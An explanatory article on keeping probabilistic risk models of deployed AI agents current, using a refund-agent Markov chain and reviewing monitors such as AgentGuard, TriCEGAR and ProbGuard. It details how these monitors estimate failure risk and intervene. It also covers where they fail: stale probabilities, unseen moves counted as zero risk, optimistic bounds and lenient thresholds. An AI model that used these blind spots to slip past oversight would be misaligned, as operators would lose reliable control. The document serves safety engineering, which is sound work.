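# Keeping probabilistic risk models of deployed AI agents up to date

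## What a probabilistic risk model of an AI agent is

A probabilistic risk model of an AI agent is a small mathematical model of the steps the agent can take in its work, with a probability for each step. The operator (the company or team that runs the agent) estimates these probabilities from the agent's logs and uses them to calculate how likely the agent is to reach a prohibited outcome, such as a payment that nobody approved. Engineers have used models from the same family to analyse airbags, pacemakers and satellites. Agents built on large language models add a difficulty because the agents, their tools and their customers all change, so probabilities estimated last month may no longer be accurate.

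### Agents, runs and failures

Here, an agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a database or a payment system and responding to the results. A run is one attempt at one task, from start to finish, and its trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) represents a trace as alternating situations and actions, where each action leads to the next situation and a "situation" includes both the agent and its surroundings.

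A failure is an outcome or action that the operator has defined in advance as unacceptable. Any operator of a refund agent would include payments that break company rules. If the agent gives up and leaves a customer waiting, it has done poor work, but this counts as a failure only if the operator included abandoned requests in the definition. A person, a program or another language model must then label each run as failed or not.

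Developers usually sum up an agent by its pass rate, the share of test tasks that it completes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Le et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical financial company that ships a refund agent after measuring a pass rate of 0.72 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The company cannot work out from this figure what would happen if the agent could take more steps per task, or how much a fallback search tool would improve the final result. It also cannot tell how many of the other 28% of runs failed harmlessly and how many ended in a wrong payment.

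An average over tasks also doesn't show how an agent behaves on each one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They switched off sampling randomness where providers allowed it, but agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt. Suppose two agents both pass 80% of the time, but one fails the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt, while the other has a one in five chance of failing any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. An operator can send the tasks the first agent fails to a human clerk, but this doesn't work for the second agent because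 it can fail on any task. On τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 airline tasks with verified answers, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so its errors could affect this ranking.

Someone operating such an agent most needs to know how risky the current run is and how risky next month's runs will be, and a pass rate is not enough to determine either. An agent about to make its third attempt at a payment is in a different position from one whose work is awaiting a final check, but the pass rate averages over both. The risk of next month's runs depends on the operational profile (the mix of tasks and conditions that the agent meets in actual use) and on how the agent behaves, both of which are fixed in a test but can change afterwards.

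### The refund agent as a Markov chain

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of the states that can come next. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. An agent's real situation includes the whole conversation and every tool result so far, which is far too much detail to count how often one situation follows another. The modeller therefore first picks an abstraction, a rule that maps detailed situations to a few states.

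Five states are enough to show how the method works for an agent that handles refund requests. In the first three, the agent plans, then acts by calling a tool, then verifies the result. The run ends in one of the other two states, when the agent either finishes the task or fails by issuing an unauthorised refund.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Acting | 1 |
| Acting | Verification | 0.90 |
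| Acting | Planning | 0.098 |
| Acting | Unauthorised refund | 0.002 |
| Verification | Task finished | 0.95 |
| Verification | Planning | 0.05 |

The operator's question is: what is the probability of ever reaching the failure state? Specialists call this a reachability question. Call the answer f, for a run that stands at planning. Since planning always leads to acting, f is also the probability at the moment of acting, and from there the run can go wrong along several routes. The agent may issue the unauthorised refund at once, with probability 0.002. It may fall back to planning, with probability 0.098, and then it faces the risk f all over again. Or it may go on to verification and return to planning from there, with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and again face f. Adding these up gives

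f = 0.002 + 0.098f + 0.045f

so 0.857f = 0.002, and f is about 0.00233. The agent issues an unauthorised refund in roughly 0.23% of runs, or one in about 430.

The same f can appear on both sides of the equation only because of the Markov assumption that each return to planning is a fresh start, however many attempts came before. If the real agent grew more careless after two rejections, the equation would be wrong.

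The result is higher than the 0.2% in the table because 0.2% is the risk of one action, and a run can contain several. After each action, the agent has a 14.3% chance of acting again, so the expected number of actions in a run is 1 + 0.143 + 0.143² + ..., which equals 1/0.857, or about 1.17. Multiplying 1.17 by 0.2% gives 0.23%. Le and colleagues do the same calculation for chains of any size using a matrix of expected visits to each state, which they take from the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell.

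With so few loops the gap is small, but it can widen without any single action becoming more dangerous. Suppose verification sent back half of the agent's work instead of 5%. The chance of another round would rise to 0.098 + 0.45 = 0.548, and f would rise to 0.002/0.452, or about 0.44%. The stricter check would nearly double the risk per run because, in this chain, the agent spends the money before the check, so every rejection gives it another chance to misspend. Monitoring only the risk per action would miss this increase.

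The chain also gives separate estimates of the risk remaining in a single run and the number of failures expected over a month, which the pass rate did not distinguish. Once a run has reached verification, its remaining risk is 0.05f, or about 0.012%, a twentieth of the risk at the start. If the agent and its customers stay as they are, 1,000 runs next month should result in about 2.3 unauthorised refunds.

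### Choices left open, and tools that do the sums

Sometimes the modeller cannot give a believable probability for the next step because it is somebody's choice. The modeller can then use a Markov decision process, which lists the actions available in each state and gives probabilities only for what follows each action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as a decision process with a single choice in every state. A policy is a rule that picks the actions, and applying one turns the decision process into an ordinary Markov chain.

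Suppose the refund agent may hand a case to a human clerk whenever the first attempt does not go through. If it always tries again, the chain above applies and the risk is 0.23%. If it always hands the case over, a run contains one action and the risk is 0.2%. An operator who does not know which policy the agent will follow, or whether it will follow the same one every day, can still state the highest and lowest probability of failure that any policy would produce.

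Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this calculation for models too large to solve by hand. Given a Markov model and a property such as "the agent eventually reaches a failure state", the program computes the probability of that property to a chosen precision, or checks whether it is below a threshold. It does this by solving equations like the one for f, one per state. The number of states grows fast. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives, and the full game has around 22,500 states. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions a study of Bluetooth whose models had more than ten billion.

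The 0.23% follows exactly from the table, but the table may not match the agent. If the true risk per action is 0.4%, the calculated risk per run is too low by about half. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) warn in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* that inaccurate or outdated parameter values give misleading results and so lead to wrong engineering decisions. A risk model is stale if its probabilities describe an earlier version or setting of the agent, and this can't be detected by checking the arithmetic.

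The operator uses the model in a repeating cycle. It collects logs, sorts each step into one of the states, and counts the moves between states. Of 1,000 logged actions, for example, 900 might lead to verification, 98 might return to planning and 2 might be unauthorised refunds. Dividing each count by the total gives the probabilities, and solving the equation gives the risk. The operator then makes a decision, such as requiring a clerk to approve any refund above a certain sum. That decision changes the agent's behaviour somewhat, so the operator collects new logs and counts again. Wang and Wei have built a system that learns its chain from traces in this way. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) argues that the unpredictability of agents changes the question from whether a system will fail to how probable its failure is within given constraints.

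### Uncertainty about the next run and about the rate

Even an operator who knew that f was exactly 0.23% could not say whether the next run would end in an unauthorised refund. That uncertainty is inherent in the process, as with dice, and no amount of logging removes it. Uncertainty about f itself is different, because more data reduces it. Two unauthorised refunds in 1,000 actions and 200 in 100,000 both give a rate of 0.2% per action, but the first estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and the second could not. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard terms, which are aleatory uncertainty for the inherent variability of a thing and epistemic uncertainty for the lack of accurate information about it.

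The distinction does not change the odds for a single run, but it makes a large difference over a month. Suppose one operator knows that f is 0.23%, and a second knows only that f is either 0.03% or 0.43%, with equal probability. Both should put the risk of the next run at 0.23% and expect 2.3 failures in 1,000 runs. The first operator has a 10% chance of a month of 1,000 runs without any failure. The second has a 38% chance, nearly all of it from the possibility that the low rate is the true one. If the high rate is true, a month without failures is very unlikely and the average is 4.3 failures. Le and colleagues prove more generally that when runs share a hidden condition, the probability that all of them succeed is at least as high as a calculation that treats them as independent would give. A month without failures is therefore weaker evidence of a low average risk than it looks, if the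 following month may bring a different hidden condition.

Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the unknown rate. The prior is that distribution before the observations are taken into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Gerasimou and Zhao describe a prior by two numbers, a best guess and a strength, where the strength is the number of observations the guess counts as. In their example, experts on a fruit-picking robot look back on 200 similar missions and estimate its average success rate at 0.8. The prior then has a best guess of 0.8 and a strength of 200, so another 200 missions would carry as much weight as the experts' estimate. The operator can use the posterior to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the unknown rate with a stated probability such as 95%.

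More logs narrow the interval for the failure rate as long as the agent stays the same. When the logs contain only two failures, or none, how narrow the interval can justifiably be depends a good deal on the prior. A narrow interval can also be out of date. For example, 100,000 actions logged last spring give a precise estimate of the failure rate of last spring's agent, which may differ from the current agent's rate.

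### Where the approach comes from

The mathematics comes from earlier work on software reliability. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (Littlewood, 1979) treated a program as a set of modules that pass control to one another at random, each liable to fail. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) built a simple Markov model from the reliability of each module and the measured probabilities of moving between modules. Cheung's starting point was that a program with known errors can still be reliable for people who do not use the defective parts. Reliability therefore depends on the users as well as the code, so a risk figure for a refund agent holds only for a particular operational profile. *Reliability of systems with Markov transfer of control* (Siegrist, 1988) studied systems that pass control between modules until they either fail or complete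 the task, which is the same structure as the refund chain.

During the same decade, computer scientists began writing algorithms to check properties of probabilistic programs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the main aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct, and that the application to software reliability came later. By 2010, researchers at the engineering company ABB had used Markov chains to evaluate an industrial control system with more than 100 components.

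These were mostly analyses of designs. Researchers began applying the models to running systems around 2009. Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009), in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, observed that experts' estimates of model parameters are rarely correct and that the true values change over time. They proposed keeping the model in use after deployment and updating its parameters with a Bayesian estimator, using data from the running system. They tested this in simulation on a chain of web services. At the same conference, Calinescu and Kwiatkowska (2009), in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, used analysis of Markov chains to adjust the settings of disk drives and data-centre clusters as conditions changed.

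Three years later, *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) made the general case. It argued that software that reconfigures itself while running can meet its requirements only under certain assumptions about its surroundings, so the requirements must be rechecked whenever those assumptions change. Its example is a medical-assistance system that analyses patient data and raises alarms. One requirement sets a limit of 0.005 on the probability that a call to the analysis service is followed by a failed alarm. In the paper's chain, that probability is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x, where y is the failure rate of the analysis service, 0.12 is the chance that an analysis calls for an alarm, and x is the failure rate of the alarm service. With y at 0.0015 and x at 0.04, the result is 0.0048, just under the limit. If x rises to 0.042, the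 result is 0.00503, which breaks the requirement. Monitoring detects the change in x, a model checker finds the violation, and the software switches to another alarm provider.

The engineers of that medical system designed its workflow, so they knew which service could call which and mainly had to learn the failure rates. A language model chooses its own next step, so the operator of a refund agent has to work out the states, the possible moves between them and the probabilities from the logs.

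## Building the model from an agent's logs

An agent's raw log is a long series of messages, tool calls and results, with no states marked. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the states, because the operator can then calculate the probabilities by counting and dividing.

### What to record at each tool call

Each tool call is a natural time to record what the agent is doing, because the agent is then reading or changing something outside itself. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) built a program that intercepts each call and saves the tool's name, its arguments and result, and a snapshot of variables the developer has selected. Some variables, such as the customer's request, describe the task and stay fixed during the run. Others mark stages of the work, such as whether the tests have passed, or count the steps and errors so far.

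For the refund agent, the snapshot before a payment might include the order number, the amount, the number of attempts so far and whether a clerk has approved the refund. If the log includes only the name of the payment tool, no choice of states can later separate authorised refunds from unauthorised ones.

Suppose one run passes through planning, acting, planning, acting and verification, then finishes. It contains two moves from planning to acting, and one each from acting to planning, from acting to verification and from verification to the finish. The program counts each type of move across all runs. For a Markov decision process, it keeps separate counts for each tool, so the probabilities describe what follows a call to that tool.

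Some runs stop before they succeed or fail, for example because a server crashed. The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the moves up to the interruption but adds no ending, which makes both success and failure look rarer per step than they are. If crashes tend to happen when the agent is already likely to fail, the method underestimates failure more than success.

### Three ways of choosing states

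The reduction to a few states has some theoretical support. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that if an agent's controller has bounded memory, a finite-state machine can describe the set of traces the agent can produce. The result doesn't extend to controllers that can read and write unlimited memory, and it doesn't specify which states an operator should use.

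One option is to have domain experts define the states. In ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, experts write predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a situation, and each state is a list of answers. For the refund agent, the questions might be whether a clerk has approved the refund, whether the amount is above the limit and whether the money has been sent. Three questions give up to eight states and ten give up to 1,024, so the experts also rule out combinations that cannot occur. This takes little code (about 200 to 250 lines in each of two domains), but someone has to know in advance which questions matter and revise them when the tools change.

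A program can also pick the questions from the data by growing a decision tree. TriCEGAR's program tries many questions about the saved variables and keeps the one whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will call next. It measures this by information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the next tool. For example, suppose the agent next looked up the order in 50 of 100 logged situations and issued a refund in the other 50. The uncertainty about the next tool is then one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If asking whether the agent has already seen the order splits the situations into two groups of 50, with 45 refunds in one and 45 lookups in the other, the uncertainty within each group is 0.47 bits. The information gain is therefore 0.53 bits.

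Now suppose that 20 of the 100 situations had no approval from a clerk, and that the agent issued a refund in half of the approved cases and half of the unapproved ones. Knowing about approval doesn't help predict the agent's next action, so the tree leaves that question out and puts both kinds of case in the same state. An agent that ignores approvals is dangerous because its next action doesn't depend on them, but this tree would hide the difference between approved and unapproved refunds. The appendix to *TriCEGAR* mentions that the tree could instead predict whether the run later breaks the safety requirement. The tree would then include the approval question, but training it requires labelled failures, and there may be very few.

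The third method is clustering. The program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* turns each step into a list of numbers based on features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code. It then groups similar steps and chooses the number of groups that best separates the steps. This requires no expert questions, but steps with similar numbers can carry very different risks. Two refunds that differ only in whether a clerk approved them may end up in the same group, since approval is one number among many.

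When the operator has already defined the failure, expert predicates are the safest starting point because they guarantee that the model keeps the distinction the failure depends on. The operator could also fix those few predicates by hand and let a tree or clustering program divide up the rest.

### AgentGuard: a model learned while the agent works

In Koohestani's AgentGuard, the developer defines the states and actions by hand in a configuration file and adds a function call to the agent's code. Every tool use then produces an event with a state, an action and the next state. A background process collects these events and updates a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies. It periodically passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, together with the properties the developer wants to check. A person can read the results, and the developer can set a threshold that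 triggers an alert or an automatic response.

Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, an existing language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. RepairAgent works in fixed stages, which become the model's states: understanding the bug, collecting information, trying a fix, and a successful or failed ending. The learned model shows patterns in the agent's behavior. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis about the bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25%. Storm can then calculate the highest probability of a successful fix, the lowest expected number of cycles to completion, or the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix. A very large expected number of cycles suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the operator may want to stop it.

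Koohestani uses the highest probability of success to predict how likely a fix is. This is too generous, because the agent would reach that probability only by always picking the best tool. Suppose that searching the code leads to a fix 60% of the time and looking for similar calls does so 20% of the time. The highest probability is 60%, but an agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls the other 25% succeeds only 50% of the time.

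AgentGuard is a proof of concept. The demonstration shows that its parts can work together on a real agent, but Koohestani did not measure whether alerts came before failures or whether acting on them prevented any. Koohestani notes that repeatedly checking the whole model could become slow for complex agents, and that developers still have to define the states manually.

### TriCEGAR: states learned from traces

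TriCEGAR, published in January 2026, replaces those hand-made states with the leaves of the decision tree. The tree's questions can compare a number with a threshold, check a flag or test whether a collection is empty. Questions about the meaning of text were still in development. The program stops splitting when no question would provide enough information, and it rebuilds the model periodically to include newer traces.

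Alongside the tree, the program keeps a trace trie, which stores the observed sequences of states and actions so that runs with the same beginning share a branch. The program uses the trie to detect paths that no run took, which merging situations creates. Suppose that in one run a clerk approves a refund and the agent pays it, while in another the clerk refuses and the agent goes back to planning. If both runs pass through the same "acting" state, the model contains a path from refusal to payment. The program can look this path up in the trie, find no run that followed it, and split the state to separate the two cases.

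Repeating this until the false paths disappear is called counterexample-guided refinement, which gives TriCEGAR its name. Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented the probabilistic version of this loop. Their prototype builds the first tree, counts the transitions, runs Storm and scores how unusual each run is.

The score is the product of the probabilities of all the steps in a run. A low score means the run took steps that were rare in the past. Since the product shrinks as a run gets longer, the program compares an unfinished run with earlier ones at fixed checkpoints, for example after 10, 20 and 30 steps.

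Koohestani and colleagues tested the pipeline on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces from randomised file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extremely long or short runs, a lopsided ratio of reads to writes, or malformed file paths. The program detected the anomalies in length and ratio, but it also raised many false alarms about ratios. Koohestani and colleagues suspect that some states cover too many different patterns. For instance, a state defined as "has written at least one file" doesn't record how many reads went with the writes.

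This experiment tested whether the program detects unusual runs, which can be harmless, and not whether a calculated failure probability was right. The prototype also calculates only two probabilities, both optimistic: the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure. In the bug-fixing example above, the lowest chance of failure is 40%, the agent's actual failure rate is 50%, and the worst choice of tool gives 80%. An alarm set to go off when the lowest chance passes 45% would not go off. An operator worried about safety should use the highest chance of failure instead.

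### Machines that replay traces well

An even simpler abstraction names each state after the agent's latest type of action. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) applied it to twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktops and serve customers. Their program combines all traces into a tree, where traces that begin with the same steps share a path until they differ. It then merges all points that the agent reached by the same type of action. It also deletes any move that occurs only once in the data, unless that move is the only way out of a state. The result has one state for each type of action, plus a starting state.

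These machines are small, with 7 to 43 states. Cho and colleagues tested them by replaying held-back traces and measuring replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the machine can follow before it reaches a move it doesn't contain. *Automata from Agent Traces*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a fitness of at least 0.997 on every dataset. On the datasets tested, the machines also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces, so they do not simply accept everything.

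Cho and colleagues also used the machines to predict which runs would fail their task. They trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were, how many errors occurred in that state and how improbable its moves were. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the eight datasets of real agent runs, the score ranged from 0.774 to 0.941. It was 0.894 on ATBench, the only dataset whose labels concern safety. On SWE-agent, a set of coding runs, a classifier given only the first half of each run scored 92% as high as one given whole runs.

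The results for stopping runs early are weaker than they look. A simple monitor on SWE-agent raised its alarm 32% of the way through a run on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904, but flagging every run would score 0.914 because 84.3% of those runs fail. On the retail customer-service tasks, only 31% of the alarms were correct.

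None of this shows that a machine's probabilities are right. Replay checks only whether a move exists, not how often it happens. If one refund agent makes an unauthorised payment in 0.2% of its actions and another in 20%, the same machine replays both perfectly. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues found that a single machine replayed the traces of four language models with a fitness of 1.000, although the models had different transition probabilities. A machine with one state, which accepts any sequence, also scores 1.000. In their tests, fitness alone predicted failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

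The high AUROC scores do not validate the probabilities either. The classifier uses message lengths and error rates, which a Markov chain leaves out. On SWE-agent, the features reached an AUROC of 0.813 in one comparison, while two methods based on transition probabilities alone reached 0.452 and 0.626. AUROC also depends only on how the runs are ranked by predicted risk, so multiplying every prediction by ten would not change it.

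Deleting moves that occur only once is especially risky when the aim is to estimate failures. Suppose one of 1,000 runs ends in an unauthorised refund at its tenth step, and the program deletes that move. The run's fitness drops to 0.9, but the average over all runs is still 0.9999. The failure state remains in the machine with no way to reach it, so the calculated risk is zero.

### Moves that never appear in the log

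Some moves are missing from the log only because it is too short. If a move occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of not seeing it in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If there are r possible moves and each occurs in at least a share p of runs, the chance of missing at least one is at most r·e^(−pN). To keep this chance below 5%, the operator needs at least ln(r/0.05)/p runs. For SWE-agent, which has 51 moves, Cho and colleagues assume that each occurs in at least 1% of runs and calculate that about 693 runs are needed. If the rarest move occurred in one run in 1,000, the operator would need about 6,900.

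Suppose the refund agent has been in the acting state 30 times. From there it can move to verification, return to planning, hand the case to a clerk or issue an unauthorised refund. The log shows 27 moves to verification, 3 to planning and none to the other two, so the raw frequency of unauthorised refunds is 0/30. Add-one smoothing adds one to the count for each of the four possible moves, which raises the estimated probability of an unauthorised refund to (0 + 1)/(30 + 4) = 1/34, or 2.9%.

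The choice between them changes the final answer enormously. With the raw frequency, the risk per run is zero, and a model checker will confirm this however precisely it calculates. With smoothing, the moves to verification and planning get probabilities of 28/34 and 4/34. If verification still sends back 5% of the work, the risk f for a run satisfies

f = 1/34 + (4/34)f + (28/34) × 0.05f

and comes to about 3.5%. One model predicts no unauthorised refunds in the next 1,000 runs and the other predicts 35, from the same 30 observations.

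AgentGuard and TriCEGAR use raw frequencies. Koohestani and colleagues chose them for TriCEGAR because a model that contains only observed behaviour makes new behaviour easy to spot. That is sensible for detecting anomalies, but in a risk calculation it gives behaviour that hasn't been seen yet a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues add one to the count of each permitted move, while Cho and colleagues add one for every type of action in the dataset.

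*On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) notes that raw frequencies do badly on a common measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite when an estimate gives zero probability to something that can happen. Smoothing the estimate by adding a constant to every count avoids this. The constant need not be one. For independent draws, a variant that adds 3/4 achieves the best worst-case error. These results concern the accuracy of the whole distribution, not of the estimate for one rare event with serious consequences.

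For that entry, the smoothed figure mostly reflects the modeller's choices. Adding 3/4 instead of 1 gives 2.3%. Using 42 types of action, as in the largest of Cho and colleagues' machines, gives 1/72, or 1.4%. Splitting "hand the case to a clerk" into two states would slightly lower the estimated risk of an unauthorised refund, even though the agent had not changed.

Thirty actions are too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure, whether the estimate is zero or 2.9%. If the true rate were 0.1% per action, 30 actions would pass without a failure 97% of the time, and at 1% they would 74% of the time. The operator should therefore store the counts, 0 failures in 30 visits, next to any probability calculated from them. Otherwise, someone reading 2.9% in the transition table can't tell whether it came from 29 failures in 1,000 actions or from none in 30.

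## Calculating risk while the agent runs

Once the operator has chosen the states and counted the moves between them, they can calculate the risk of a run in progress. A model checker finds the probability of failure from every state in the model, so a monitor can look up the current state after each step and stop the agent when the risk is too high. How useful this is depends on the limit the operator sets and on how much data was used to estimate the probabilities.

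### From a question to equations

The model checker gives each state an unknown, which is the probability that a run now in that state will eventually fail. This is 1 for the failure state and 0 for the finished state. For any other state it is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each. Let h, r and v be the probabilities that acting leads to an unauthorised refund, back to planning, and to verification. The refund agent's earlier equation then becomes f = h + rf + 0.05vf, so

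f = h / (1 − r − 0.05v)

With h = 0.002, r = 0.098 and v = 0.90, this is the 0.23% found earlier.

Before solving the equations, the program finds states with no path to failure and sets their values to zero. Without this step, the finished state, which leads only to itself, would have the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

### When the agent can choose its action

In a Markov decision process, each available action has its own weighted average. The model checker uses the largest to find the maximum probability of failure and the smallest to find the minimum.

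Suppose the refund agent can use either of two payment tools. The first has the probabilities above. The second makes an unauthorised refund in only 0.15% of calls, but it sends the agent back to planning half the time and to verification in the remaining 49.85%. The maximum then satisfies

f = the larger of (0.002 + 0.143f) and (0.0015 + 0.525f)

One way to solve this is to start from f = 0 and recalculate until the value settles. The first pass picks the first tool, with 0.2% against 0.15%. The second pass picks the second tool, with 0.255% against 0.229%, because it now counts the extra attempts. The value settles at the maximum risk, 0.32%, which comes from always using the second tool. The minimum is 0.23%, from always using the first. The second tool is therefore riskier per run, even though it is safer per call. Any way of switching between the two gives a risk within this range.

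If the operator knows how often the agent picks each tool, it can calculate a single figure for the risk. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) weights the probabilities after each action by how often the policy picks that action. An agent that uses the first tool for 75% of its calls has a risk of 0.25%. That figure holds only while the agent picks tools at the same rates, whereas the maximum holds whatever it picks.

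### Solving once and substituting later

The formula for f uses variables instead of fixed numbers, so the operator needs to derive it only once. If the latest 1,000 actions include 3 unauthorised refunds, 197 returns to planning and 800 moves to verification, the new risk is 0.003 / (1 − 0.197 − 0.04), or 0.39%. Parametric model checking does this for larger models. A program does the slow algebra before deployment, and the running system only substitutes new probabilities.

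*Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, by Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi, describes a version called WM ("working mom"), which derives a formula before the system runs and evaluates it at run time. The paper's example is a web application with ten states and five probabilities that can change, such as how often a cache already holds the requested data. A formula with ten terms gives the probability of handling a request successfully, and the running system compares the result with a required 99.9%.

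The method suits models in which only a few probabilities change and the engineers know in advance which ones. Filieri and colleagues warn that it becomes impractical if many probabilities vary. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (2021) extends the method to larger models by splitting them into fragments, deriving formulas for each fragment, and combining the formulas in a smaller model where each fragment is a single state. A language-model agent may also start taking actions that the formula doesn't include. If the operator gives the refund agent a new tool, for example, the operator has to derive the formula again, not just update h, r and v.

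Substitution also skips checks that a model checker would normally make. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, derive formulas for a robot that helps people put on clothes. In one of them, the probability that a snagged garment gets worse unnoticed is

(99 − 98p − 100pq) / (100 − 88p)

where p is the chance of detecting a possible snag at each step and q is the chance that the robot then keeps watching without acting. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the result is 8.7%. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it is −164%. The 88 comes from a fixed 88% chance that the robot starts dealing with a snag it has detected, which leaves at most 12% for q. A program that substitutes new values should therefore check that the probabilities leaving each state still add up to one.

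### How ProbGuard monitors an agent

ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in 2026, applies these calculations to agents. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates come from this rule and record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard learns the chain from past traces. In those traces, the robot made 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in kitchen" and turned on the stove in 31 of them, or about 17%.

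While the agent works, the monitor identifies the agent's current state. PRISM, a widely used model checker, then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from there. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold set by the operator. With a threshold of 90%, for example, it intervenes in a state with an 86% chance of staying safe. The monitor can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky move. After a warning, the agent can still choose its next action.

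For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. The countdown starts at 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, and if it runs out before the car moves, the model enters a violation state. Checking the deadline is then an ordinary reachability question, though the countdown makes the model larger.

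Calculating the probability takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. ProbGuard reduces this to 28 milliseconds for 16 states and under 50 for 32 by calculating the answer for every state in advance and storing the results. The stored results stay correct for the model only because ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and does not update the model while the agent runs. If new observations changed the model's probabilities, ProbGuard would have to recalculate the whole table, whereas with a parametric formula it would only have to substitute the new probabilities.

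### Results on household tasks

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on a simulated household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned each task's chain from 30 traces.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
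| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but lost 82% of the completed tasks. Stopping runs at random would reduce both by the same proportion, so a better test of the monitor is the number of unsafe runs that remain per 100 completed tasks. This number was 68 without a monitor and 26 when runs were stopped at a threshold of 0.7, so the monitor separates risky runs from safe ones to some extent. Raising the threshold to 0.9 halved both the unsafe runs and the completed tasks, as stopping half of the remaining runs at random would have done, and only reduced the number to 25.

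Warning the agent worked much better. It resulted in 29 unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks, nearly as good a ratio as under the strictest stopping rule, and the agent completed more than four times as many tasks. But one run in seven still had an unsafe outcome, so an operator could not rely on warnings alone where a single failure would be very harmful.

### Results on driving

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Wang and Wei included Apollo, which is not a language model, to show that the monitor doesn't depend on how a system chooses its actions. In seven scenarios, they measured how long before a traffic violation or collision the monitor gave its first warning.

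The monitor gave a warning in every scenario, up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7. But at that threshold it also raised a false alarm on every safe drive, so the long warning time doesn't show that it could tell dangerous drives from safe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

Only the threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that threshold, warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and in three of the seven scenarios the car had less than a second to react. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, so the shortest warning would arrive too late to use.

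With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor intervenes only when a violation is more than 70% likely. In a difficult left turn, the model estimated a 57% risk of collision when another vehicle had priority, so the monitor would not have intervened. Either the car was in serious danger and the threshold was far too lenient, or the estimate was too high. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the learned model. The operational profile may also have contributed, since they took the violation scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations, and ordinary driving is safer.

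### Choosing a threshold and a time horizon

An operator can derive the threshold for intervening from costs. Suppose handing a refund to a clerk costs $5 and prevents the failure, while an unauthorised refund costs $200. Handing over then saves money on average whenever the risk is above 5/200, or 2.5%, so the monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.975. In the five-state refund chain, no run still in progress has a risk above 0.23%, so this monitor would never intervene. The chain would need a separate state for dangerous situations, such as "about to pay without approval".

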